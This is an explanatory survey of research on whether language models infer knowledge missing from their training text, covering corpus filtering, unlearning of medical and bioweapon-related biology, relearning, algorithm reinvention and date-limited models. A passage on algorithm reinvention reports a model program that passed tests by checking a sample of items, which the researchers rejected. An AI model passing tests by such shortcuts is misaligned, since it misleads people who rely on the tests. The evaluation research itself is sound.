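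In the basic experiment, researchers train two models of the same design, one on the full text and the other on the same text with every sentence containing a particular pattern removed. They then test both models on the pattern in new sentences. If only the model trained on the full text does better than guessing, it must have learned the pattern from the deleted sentences. If the other model also does well, it learned the pattern from something else, which the researchers then have to identify.

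Deleting sentences also leaves less text for training, which could lower the model's scores whatever the sentences contained. To control for this, researchers add other sentences to the filtered corpus, or train another model on a corpus with randomly chosen sentences deleted.

Most of these experiments concern grammar, because software can label the structure of every sentence and find nearly all instances of a pattern. Facts are harder to remove, because people can word a fact in many ways or spread it over several sentences.

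### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days" but also accept "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 instances of this construction in a corpus of 100 million words and 11.5 million utterances. They trained small models on the full corpus and on a version without those instances.

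To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty ones:

- a five beautiful days (wrong order)
- beautiful five days (no article)
- a five days (no adjective)
- a beautiful days (no number)

The models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and those trained without the construction passed 47%. Guessing would pass 6.25%. Simpler models that only count runs of two or four words passed none, even when trained on the full corpus.

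The 47% might be due to instances that the filter missed. In a final check by hand, the filter had caught 17 of 18 instances. Misra and Mahowald also tested how much a leak could matter by planting 300 phrases in an impossible order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". The models learned almost nothing from them. Three hundred real instances could have taught the models more, because impossible orders seem harder to learn than real ones. Even models that saw the impossible order in place of every real instance passed only 37% of the items that tested it.

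Deleting related phrases as well gives better evidence for inference. Misra and Mahowald removed expressions that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". This lowered the probability the models assigned to the unseen construction by 36.5% on average. Removing at least as much unrelated text had a smaller effect. Surprisingly, removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which look most like the construction, also had a smaller effect.

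Some of the models' success came simply from learning what usually follows "a" or "an". In ordinary text, adjectives follow these words about 15 times as often as numbers do. Deleting sentences until the two were equally common in that position also made the models assign the construction a much lower probability. The general pattern helps a model reject "a five beautiful days", but it isn't specific to the construction.

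### Rules for which there is hardly any direct evidence

Abhinav Patil and colleagues extended the method to 15 grammatical patterns in *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), using about 83 million words of Wikipedia. One test pair is "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". "Victoria" is the nearest noun, but the last word has to match "adults". Patil and colleagues deleted training sentences in which a word like "themselves" had a subject containing a relative clause, such as "who left Victoria". The model then had only simpler sentences from which to learn that the word matches the subject and not the nearest noun.

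Patil and colleagues concluded that models do generalise from indirect evidence. Deleting the direct evidence generally had only modest effects, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

Oba and colleagues got the opposite result when they added sentences to the training text instead of deleting them. The added sentences used invented words such as "wug" and gave either direct evidence ("wug loves herself") or indirect evidence ("wug helping the child loves herself"). The models learned from the direct sentences but did not generalise from the indirect ones. This design avoids the main weakness of filtering, because an invented word has no earlier uses for a filter to miss. It also tests something different, because the model has to learn about a new word and not only a new arrangement of old ones.

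According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, children learn some rules for which they hear almost no direct evidence, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four such rules. The models were trained on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly as many words as a child hears by the age of five.

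- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is possible, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- **Reflexives:** in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word cannot be "himself".
- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is possible, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Wanna:** "When do you wanna laugh?" is possible, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

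Yang and colleagues removed all the direct evidence from one corpus. They made a second corpus with the same number of sentences, but with direct evidence put back at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives. The table shows how often models trained on 50 million words preferred the correct sentence of a pair, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a model that only counts runs of up to five words.

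| Rule | Transformer, direct evidence removed | Transformer, direct evidence put back | Word counts, direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Reflexives | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| Islands | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| Wanna | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn all four rules from indirect evidence, because their scores are above chance even with 10 million words of training text. This is convincing for reflexives and islands, where the transformer clearly beats the word counts, but not for questions. On questions, the transformer barely beats guessing and does worse than the word counts, which cannot represent sentence structure.

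The table also shows that putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect at this scale. The largest difference is for "wanna", although the sentences put back were about questions and reflexives. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common. The results for "wanna" also varied a lot between training runs, so a difference of three points for reflexives could easily be chance.

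### Did the filters miss something?

An above-chance score without direct evidence has two possible explanations. Either the model inferred the pattern, or the filter left some instances behind. Influence functions offer a way to investigate. They estimate how a model's results would change if a particular sentence had been missing from its training text:

change in error on the test ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

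N is the number of training sentences. g lists how much the model's error on the sentence would change with a small change in each parameter, and q lists the same for its error on the test. H describes how the average training error curves around the model's final parameters. The estimate is large and positive when the same parameter changes would reduce the error on both the sentence and the test, which means the model would have done worse on the test without that sentence.

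The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. Dai and colleagues therefore checked their estimates by retraining, using the 15 patterns and the filters of Patil and colleagues. For each pattern, they ranked about 2.4 million sentences by influence, set aside those the filter counted as direct evidence, and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

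Deleting the sentences tied to a pattern and retraining lowered accuracy on that pattern more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern and for all five models trained on the full corpus. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to the pattern, since deleting its sentences lowered accuracy on other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points.

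Those results show that models use indirect evidence, but they don't show that models could do without direct evidence, because it stayed in the corpus. Dai and colleagues also found that deleting 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct ones, in the five cases where there were enough direct ones to compare. But the comparison favoured the indirect sentences, because they chose those for their influence and the direct ones at random.

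The examples show that how far a model must generalise depends on how direct evidence is defined. For the rule about "themselves" after a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has no relative clause, so a model that learns from it still has to extend the rule to a more complicated subject. For the rule that "this" goes with singular nouns and "those" with plural ones, one influential sentence ended in "those products". It counted as indirect evidence only because the filter removes this pattern just for the nouns used in the test, which don't include "products". Most people would call that sentence direct evidence. A model that learns from it only has to apply the rule to a different noun.

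Nobody checked by hand how many direct examples remained among the 60,000 sentences. Dai and colleagues expect that few did, because Patil and colleagues preferred filters that delete too much.

### A larger test with stricter results

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than earlier filtering experiments on grammar used. They chose four patterns that they expected to depend on specific, recognisable sentences. At the two largest scales, removing the direct evidence reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of them: reflexives, one kind of island, and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore").

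The fourth pattern allows sentences such as "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Models still did well on it after filtering, but Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some instances. Given Oba and colleagues' negative result, they also ask whether models in earlier filtering experiments really generalised or only scored a little above chance because of leftover word combinations.

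The case against inference is weaker than "three out of four" suggests. For the island pattern, the model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens scored only 58.7%, and the model trained without the direct evidence scored 44.5%. The full model had hardly learned the rule, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a model could learn it. The fall for "anymore" and similar words is much clearer, from 86% to 54%, but it rests on 100 test pairs and one training run for each model.

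That test was also unusually hard, because removing every correct use of "anymore" probably removes most sentences that contain the word. This makes the test closer to the earlier example of a colour missing from the training text than to a missing pair of familiar words. By contrast, Misra and Mahowald's models had seen every word in "a beautiful five days" thousands of times.

Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences they had removed from the twin, so they could also test the influence functions. They looked at the ten most influential sentences for each test item in a model trained on the full text. With the best methods, the share of these sentences containing the relevant pattern was up to 86% for "there are", up to about half for islands and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives. A standard keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time.

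Many of the other influential sentences were related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". Researchers can therefore use influence functions to find sentences worth reading, some of which may be leaks. They cannot use them to show that a corpus has no leaks, and for some patterns a keyword search is more reliable.

### Removing facts

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same comparison for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. They trained an otherwise identical model after deleting every sentence that contained both names. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted every sentence that contained it without the other.

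A fact counted as known if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings, which would almost never happen by random guessing. The share of known facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but the details suggest that the twin's inference was less impressive than this small drop implies. The twin lost 261 facts that the full model knew. Since the net loss was only about 100, it must have gained about 160 that the full model did not know, which is more than a quarter of all the facts the twin knew.

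Sindlinger and colleagues point to the multiple-choice test to explain how the twin got 160 facts right after their evidence was removed. If a model has never seen "Warsaw", it no longer favours that name over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it picks "Prague". They also cite earlier work suggesting that models can recall a fact without matching text because some answers are likely in general or because related facts help. None of this requires the model to piece together scattered clues, so it seems unlikely that removing the evidence led the twin to work out the facts.

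### Identifying a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model can piece together scattered clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, they removed nothing from the pretraining data, but spread clues to a fact across the fine-tuning data so that no single example revealed it. They wanted to know whether censoring dangerous knowledge, such as how to make pathogens, would work if hints remained in other documents.

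Treutlein and colleagues gave five large cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about the cities' locations. One statement gives the distance between Santiago and "City 50337" as 11,800 kilometres, which places the city on a circle around Santiago. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which may cross the first at two points, and a third distance can show which point is right. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and each distance included a random error of up to 200 kilometres.

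Without writing out any reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries. It gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. A model without this fine-tuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have identified the cities during training, not by recalling the statements when it read the question.

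However, Treutlein and colleagues chose the cities to suit the model. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris, but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The instructions also said that each code stood for a real city, which narrowed the possible answers.

Results on their other tasks varied:

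- **Functions:** after training on inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write out simple rules such as "add 14", and even "add 883". It struggled with rules that combine multiplication and addition.
- **Coins:** some models trained on single flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and others on one that does so 80% of the time. All of them said 80% was more likely, but models trained on the 80% coin usually said so more strongly. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.
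- **Unnamed functions:** the training examples mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-3.5 learned to continue the examples almost perfectly, but was poor at saying which two functions it had learned, though still better than the baseline.

The last result is probably the closest to real censorship, because ordinary text doesn't label the missing fact with a code name. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to piece together anything as complex as a dangerous procedure.

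### Have later models done better?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models, including the one about cities. Size could explain this, but the models may also have differed in design and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them.

Results with other models don't show steady progress. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tests on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When they used a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of parameters added to every layer, the model almost never identified the hidden city or function. Fine-tuning a single layer worked much better for functions and had some success with cities. They think training fewer parameters probably kept the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

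Wang and colleagues also found that the successful fine-tuning roughly amounted to adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, pushing it in one direction. Training only such a list, and adding it wherever the code name appeared, worked too. Their hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the model already had an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, and that fine-tuning linked the code name to it, making everything the model knew about Tokyo available for "City 50337". This fits awkwardly with the fact that the learned list looked very different from the one they got by subtracting the model's response to the code name from its response to the real name.

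If the hypothesis is right, the city test shows that a model can use scattered descriptions to identify something it learned about in pretraining, so a code name may not be enough to hide a famous city. The test doesn't show that a model could form a concept that was also missing from its pretraining.

Other hidden-fact experiments have the same limit. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) fine-tunes a Gemma 2 9B model to give hints about a secret word that never appears in the fine-tuning text. However, the word was an ordinary one in pretraining, and a more capable model with access to it wrote the hints used for fine-tuning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began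 to behave in general as if it were living in that century. That model's pretraining text also included plenty about the nineteenth century.

Larger models may be worse at this kind of inference when new facts are scarce. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tests whether models that learn new facts about some members of a category extend them to other members. More pretraining helped, but when models of different sizes were trained on the same amount of new text, the larger ones generalised less. The proposed explanation is that larger models memorise the individual facts faster, so learning the general rule helps them less. This result differs from that of the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, but the tasks and models are too different for the two results to contradict each other directly.

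### How much should a filter remove?

In the experiments that succeeded, the training text still contained nearly everything the model needed. "A beautiful five days" consists of common words, and the text still contained "a few days". The hidden city was Paris or Tokyo, both of which were covered extensively in the model's training text. In the clearest failure, the filter probably removed most uses of the words themselves. Models seem fairly good at inferring what is missing when the training text includes the parts and similar combinations, or when they only have to link a new name to something the text already covers. There is much less evidence that they can do so when the related material has also been removed.

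A single comparison between a full and a filtered corpus therefore cannot settle how well a model infers. A narrow filter may leave in direct examples, or nearly direct ones such as "those products", and the model's success will then look like inference. If the filter is too broad, it may also remove the facts needed for the inference, so the model would be expected to fail. Misra and Mahowald's approach is more informative because they removed the construction first and then several kinds of related phrase, which let them see which deletions mattered.

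Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model have reason to choose the broad filter, since they don't care whether the model fails for lack of ability or lack of evidence. Someone testing whether a model can discover a conclusion has to remove it from the training text while keeping the premises. This is feasible for a four-word phrase, where linguists can list the likely premises in advance, but much harder for a whole scientific subject.

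## How can a whole subject be withheld, and can a model then reinvent it?

Researchers can withhold a whole subject by filtering it out of the text before pretraining. They can also train a model on everything and then use unlearning, which changes the model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge. Filtering gives more assurance that the knowledge is absent, but it requires training a new model for each subject. Unlearning takes much less compute, but it is harder to tell what knowledge has been removed.

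### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They removed medicine from a large collection of educational web pages, aiming to keep related subjects, especially biology.

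Most filters delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens instead, because a page about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about food poisoning. They labelled a sample of text as follows:

1. Run the text through Gemma 2 9B and break down its internal state at each token with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites the state as thousands of numbers, most of them zero, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable topic.
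2. Have other models describe what each number responds to, and keep the 600 that have reliable descriptions and relate to medicine.
3. Label a token as medical if at least two of these numbers are far above their average.
4. Extend the label to any neighbouring token for which at least one of the numbers is positive, and repeat until nothing changes. This catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

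Labelling all the training text this way would have cost too much, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a cheaper classifier. It combines two small models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" show whether it means a disease or a computer program. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

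The strictest version of the filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder. A milder version left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them.

To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models on text from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to the models' ability in biology. This is because medical content is scattered thinly across many documents. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, so a document filter must either leave some medical content in or delete a lot of other text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical.

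The largest models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On free-response health questions, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects.

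### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predicted medical articles. They plotted the prediction error of unfiltered models against the computing power used to train them, then read off how much an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered one:

slowdown = computing power used by the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model would need for the same error

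For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with the strictest token filter and about 30-fold with document filtering. Rathi and Radford increased model size and training text together, so computing power grows roughly with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the largest model trained with the strictest token filter predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model about 80 times smaller and trained on about 80 times less text.

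By this estimate, the matching unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the exact figure seems to depend on extrapolating the trend to models smaller than any in the series. The direction of the trend is clearer, because the slowdown grew steadily with model size.

The 7,000-fold slowdown applies only while the model keeps training on filtered text, so it does not mean that medicine becomes 7,000 times harder to learn. Marosi and Antal (2026) point out in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning on medical text brought Rathi and Radford's filtered models level with unfiltered ones using less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining. The share was even smaller for larger models.

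*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made relearning harder by alternating ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately increased the model's error on medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical articles to catch up as one trained only on filtered text. This resistance may be useful for safety, but it would spoil a test of discovery, which needs a model that has not learned the subject but can still learn it normally.

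### How much of a withheld skill comes from the rest of the data?

Marosi and Antal used chess to study why relearning takes so little training. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games, but did not train some of them on moves made in check, when a player must deal with a threat to the king.

One such model gave about half of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. However, in positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply it rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for guessing. The model had learned from the rest of the games what a good reply looks like, but not that it had to respond to the check.

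Those models had still seen players respond to check in the game records, so Marosi and Antal trained others on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

When Marosi and Antal restored the withheld training data, the model needed only a small amount of it. The first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model would need to learn the skill, moved a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training to learn an equally difficult but arbitrary rule, so they had a head start on this skill and were not just quick learners in general.

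In a test of discovery, a model that fails completely on a withheld subject may lack only one small piece of it, and a few leaked documents could supply that piece. The test would then measure how well the filter worked rather than what the model could infer.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a different subject from the training data of larger models: biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. They had a language model collect technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained two or more of those terms. This deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, they also tried a less strict version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half.

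The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss in unrelated subjects. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable check, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set, where guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

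They then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and use a technical passage.

A test of discovery needs a model like this, which lacks the conclusion but can still work with the evidence. However, O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so a model could often succeed by finding the right phrase in it. The results do not show that a filtered model could reach a conclusion that requires combining several facts.

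### How much chemistry must go with a discovery in chemistry?

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model can work out that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, as August Kekulé proposed in 1865. To keep the answer out of the training data, they would have to delete much of organic chemistry and a good deal of pharmacology, not just the sentences that state it. Chemists describe a huge number of drugs, dyes and plastics as benzene rings with other atoms attached, so even a page about the structure of aspirin reveals the answer.

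To test whether a model can reinvent benzene's ring structure, researchers would have to remove the ring from the training data but keep the evidence for it. Benzene has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms, and carbon normally forms four bonds. Replacing any one hydrogen atom with chlorine gives the same compound, which suggests that all six positions are equivalent. Modern textbooks often mention these facts while explaining the ring, so a filter that removes whole documents would delete them too. A filter that removes individual tokens could keep them, but the gaps might reveal the answer. For example, a model could probably guess the missing word in "benzene is a ____ of six carbon atoms".

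There is no neutral way to draw this boundary. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics of medical exams. It includes virology, human physiology and medical genetics, but not public health, psychiatry or other areas of genetics. That is reasonable if the goal is to lower exam scores. But in a test of whether a model could work out that germs cause disease, the same definition might remove observations of patients that the model needs and leave in public health articles that take the answer for granted.

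If the training text stops at a date before a discovery, it also excludes the discovery's consequences. Researchers who want to withhold a single modern result have to decide for themselves which related material to remove with it.

### Removing a result and everything that leads to it

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can rediscover a result after unlearning it. Researchers choose a result, such as a theorem, and list its "forget-closure", which consists of every statement and paraphrase of it, the intermediate results that imply it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. They make the model unlearn everything on the list and check that neither rewording a question nor brief further training recovers any of it. They then give the model a set of permitted premises and ask it to derive the result.

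Yang suggests starting with mathematical proofs and algorithms, because a program should be able to check the model's answer. In chemistry, researchers could withhold a known way of making a compound and ask the model to find it again from the rules of chemical reactions. The paper contains no experiments.

Defining the forget-closure raises the boundary problem again. A literal definition would include the permitted premises, since the result has to follow from them. Yang avoids this by exempting axioms and basic tools, but the difficulty of the test then depends on how far the exemption extends. The test is easy if the model keeps an intermediate result one step away from the theorem, but if it loses all the intermediate results, it may have to reconstruct work that took mathematicians decades. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the model was allowed to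 keep.

### Reinventing twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned this proposal into an experiment. (This is a different group from the one behind DataAlchemy.) They chose 20 algorithms, including Euclid's for finding the greatest common divisor, Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's for multiplying matrices quickly. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they made a separate copy of each model and made it unlearn that algorithm.

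The unlearning had two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples of not knowing the algorithm. To make these, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the original model's confused reply, then put the name back. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, with a judge model rewarding answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. They started the model's replies with words such as "Okay, I remember it", so that it could not succeed just by learning to open with a refusal. The model also trained on other mathematics and programming problems to preserve its general ability.

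Zhao and colleagues then gave each unlearned model programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. The model could run code, submit solutions and revise them over up to 20 rounds, with feedback from a second copy of itself. A solution had to pass all the tests within a time limit. Each problem had three versions: one with no hint, one with a hint about the general idea and one with step-by-step instructions. Even the versions without a hint contained clues. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm implied that a suitable method existed, because it told the model to invent one and specified how fast it had to be.

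The table gives the average share of successful attempts over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms in 128 attempts each. A programming site's difficulty ratings predicted the outcome fairly well. All 11 were among the 12 algorithms rated easiest, and no model recovered any of the six rated harder or the two without a rating.

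Some of these failures are weak evidence about invention because the models rarely or never succeeded even before unlearning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had succeeded less than 2% of the time on six of the nine unrecovered algorithms, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking had never succeeded with Strassen's. Failure on the easiest of the nine is stronger evidence. That algorithm finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, using a single pass and almost no memory. All three original models usually succeeded, but none of the unlearned ones did without a hint. One program written by Gemma passed the tests by checking 64 items chosen in a scrambled order, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because it could fail on other lists.

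Feedback helped the models succeed more often, but it did not help them recover more of the algorithms. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts, and its answers got shorter as it failed. Feedback from a copy of itself raised this rate to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model that had not unlearned anything raised it to 36.6%. The model recovered half of the algorithms in each of the three cases.

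### Barring the algorithm's name

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues only stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing the models' parameters. They blocked the tokens that begin the name, along with the names of related algorithms. The models then produced misspellings such as "Dijsktra", so the researchers blocked those too.

This experiment used two of the earlier models and two larger ones. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. Relative to its original value, it fell by 19 to 39% depending on the model, with the smallest drops in the two larger models. The decline was steepest for some of the harder algorithms. Both smaller models usually succeeded with Stoer and Wagner's method for splitting a network at its weakest point, but never succeeded once they could not name it.

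Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on memory, with the name acting as a cue. This is plausible, but blocking tokens also makes it harder to write anything else. For one model, the list of blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm had 42 entries, including the single letters "d" and "f", which are common in code. Average scores on general programming and mathematics tests fell by 3.7 and 6.0 points, so this side effect probably explains only part of the drop. The models still solved at least one problem for 92.5% of the algorithms, down from 98.8%, so the name often helped but was rarely essential.

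### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

The ideal comparison would be a model that had never encountered the algorithm. An unlearned model differs from it in two ways that affect the success rate:

observed rate = rate without any exposure + successes from leftover memory − successes lost to damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the observed rate as an approximate upper bound on how often a model could invent the algorithm, because unlearning is rarely complete. A model that retains some knowledge of the algorithm should do at least as well as one that never learned it, unless unlearning harms the model more than the retained knowledge helps.

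There is good evidence that models can retain knowledge after being trained to forget it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used one set of questions to train a model to forget claims from computer science papers. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on those questions, but only from 89% to 88% on differently worded questions about the same claims. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that emphasising the right words in a prompt can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge without further training.

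The Gemma model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm recovered it in 88% of attempts, but it also still revealed the algorithm in about 26% of its answers to direct questions. It still knew Prim's algorithm too, which builds a network in a very similar way but compares different distances at each step. Leftover memory of Dijkstra's seems more likely than this similarity to explain the recovery, because the similarity did not help much in the other direction. The Gemma model that had unlearned Prim's algorithm recovered Prim's in only 3% of attempts.

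Unlearning also appears to damage a model's other abilities. After unlearning, Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68%. The copy that had unlearned a method for reversing a text-compression step scored 46%, and it recovered that method only when given step-by-step instructions. More thorough removal can do more damage. In one of Paul and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model forgot medical claims however the questions were worded, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 47%.

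The reinforcement learning may have done more specific damage by teaching the model to avoid the idea it later had to find. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward whenever an answer correctly described how the algorithm works, even if the model presented this as a new derivation. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this effect by leaving programming problems out of the unlearning data, and they point out that the models did much better with step-by-step instructions. But those instructions supply the idea, so the improvement shows only that the models can still carry it out. It doesn't show whether the training discouraged them from proposing the idea themselves.

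Damage from unlearning may explain why no model recovered nine of the algorithms without hints. For the other eleven, some of the successes may have come from leftover memory. Testing each unlearned model on the other 19 algorithms would estimate the general damage, but it would not show whether the model had learned to avoid one particular idea. To find that out, researchers would need a model pretrained without the algorithm.

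## How are models limited to the text of an earlier period built?

Edsger Dijkstra published his shortest-route algorithm in 1959, so a model trained only on earlier text needs no unlearning to remove it. Owain Evans argues for such models in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which gave them their name.

### What vintage models are for

Evans mainly has forecasting and invention in mind. Researchers could train a model on text up to 2019 and ask it about the next five years. It might not predict the pandemic, but they could give it the early reports and see whether it predicted what came next. They could also test whether a model trained on text up to 1989 could come up with the web or blockchains, and whether one trained on text up to 1600 could come up with Newton's laws or probability theory. To measure how original an idea was, they could train a model on text from before the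 idea appeared and compute how improbable the text that introduced it is under that model.

Data and cost are the obvious obstacles. Evans estimates that a state-of-the-art model might need 50 trillion words and cost over $200 million to train. He is not very worried about the data, because much of the best text for science and forecasting, such as papers, statistics and encyclopedias, survives from as far back as 1900. The missing text is mostly casual writing of the kind found on social media. The gap is more serious for earlier dates, since engineers in 1800 knew a great deal that they never wrote down.

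### One training run, many cutoffs

Evans suggests training in date order and forking the model as a way to save money. Developers would train a model on text up to 2021, keep a copy, and continue training the original on text from 2022 to 2024. This would give them two models with different cutoffs for little more than the price of one.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used this method to build ChronoGPT in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They first trained a model on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, making about three passes over the data, then continued training it on 65 billion tokens from 2000 to 2024. They saved 26 copies of the model, one for each year from 1999 to 2024.

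Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, did the same on a larger scale, with up to 4 billion parameters, a trillion tokens of web text and a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. They conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. On a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, their largest model scored 72.2%, close to the 76.0% of Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. On easy school science questions, it scored 54.4% against 81.8%. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of a cutoff, because they used the 2024 model, whose cutoff excluded almost no text. The gap between the models probably comes from differences in the data and the amount of training.

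With forking, the 2024 copy has trained on more text than the 1999 copy as well as on later text, so either could cause a difference between them. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by training twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip.

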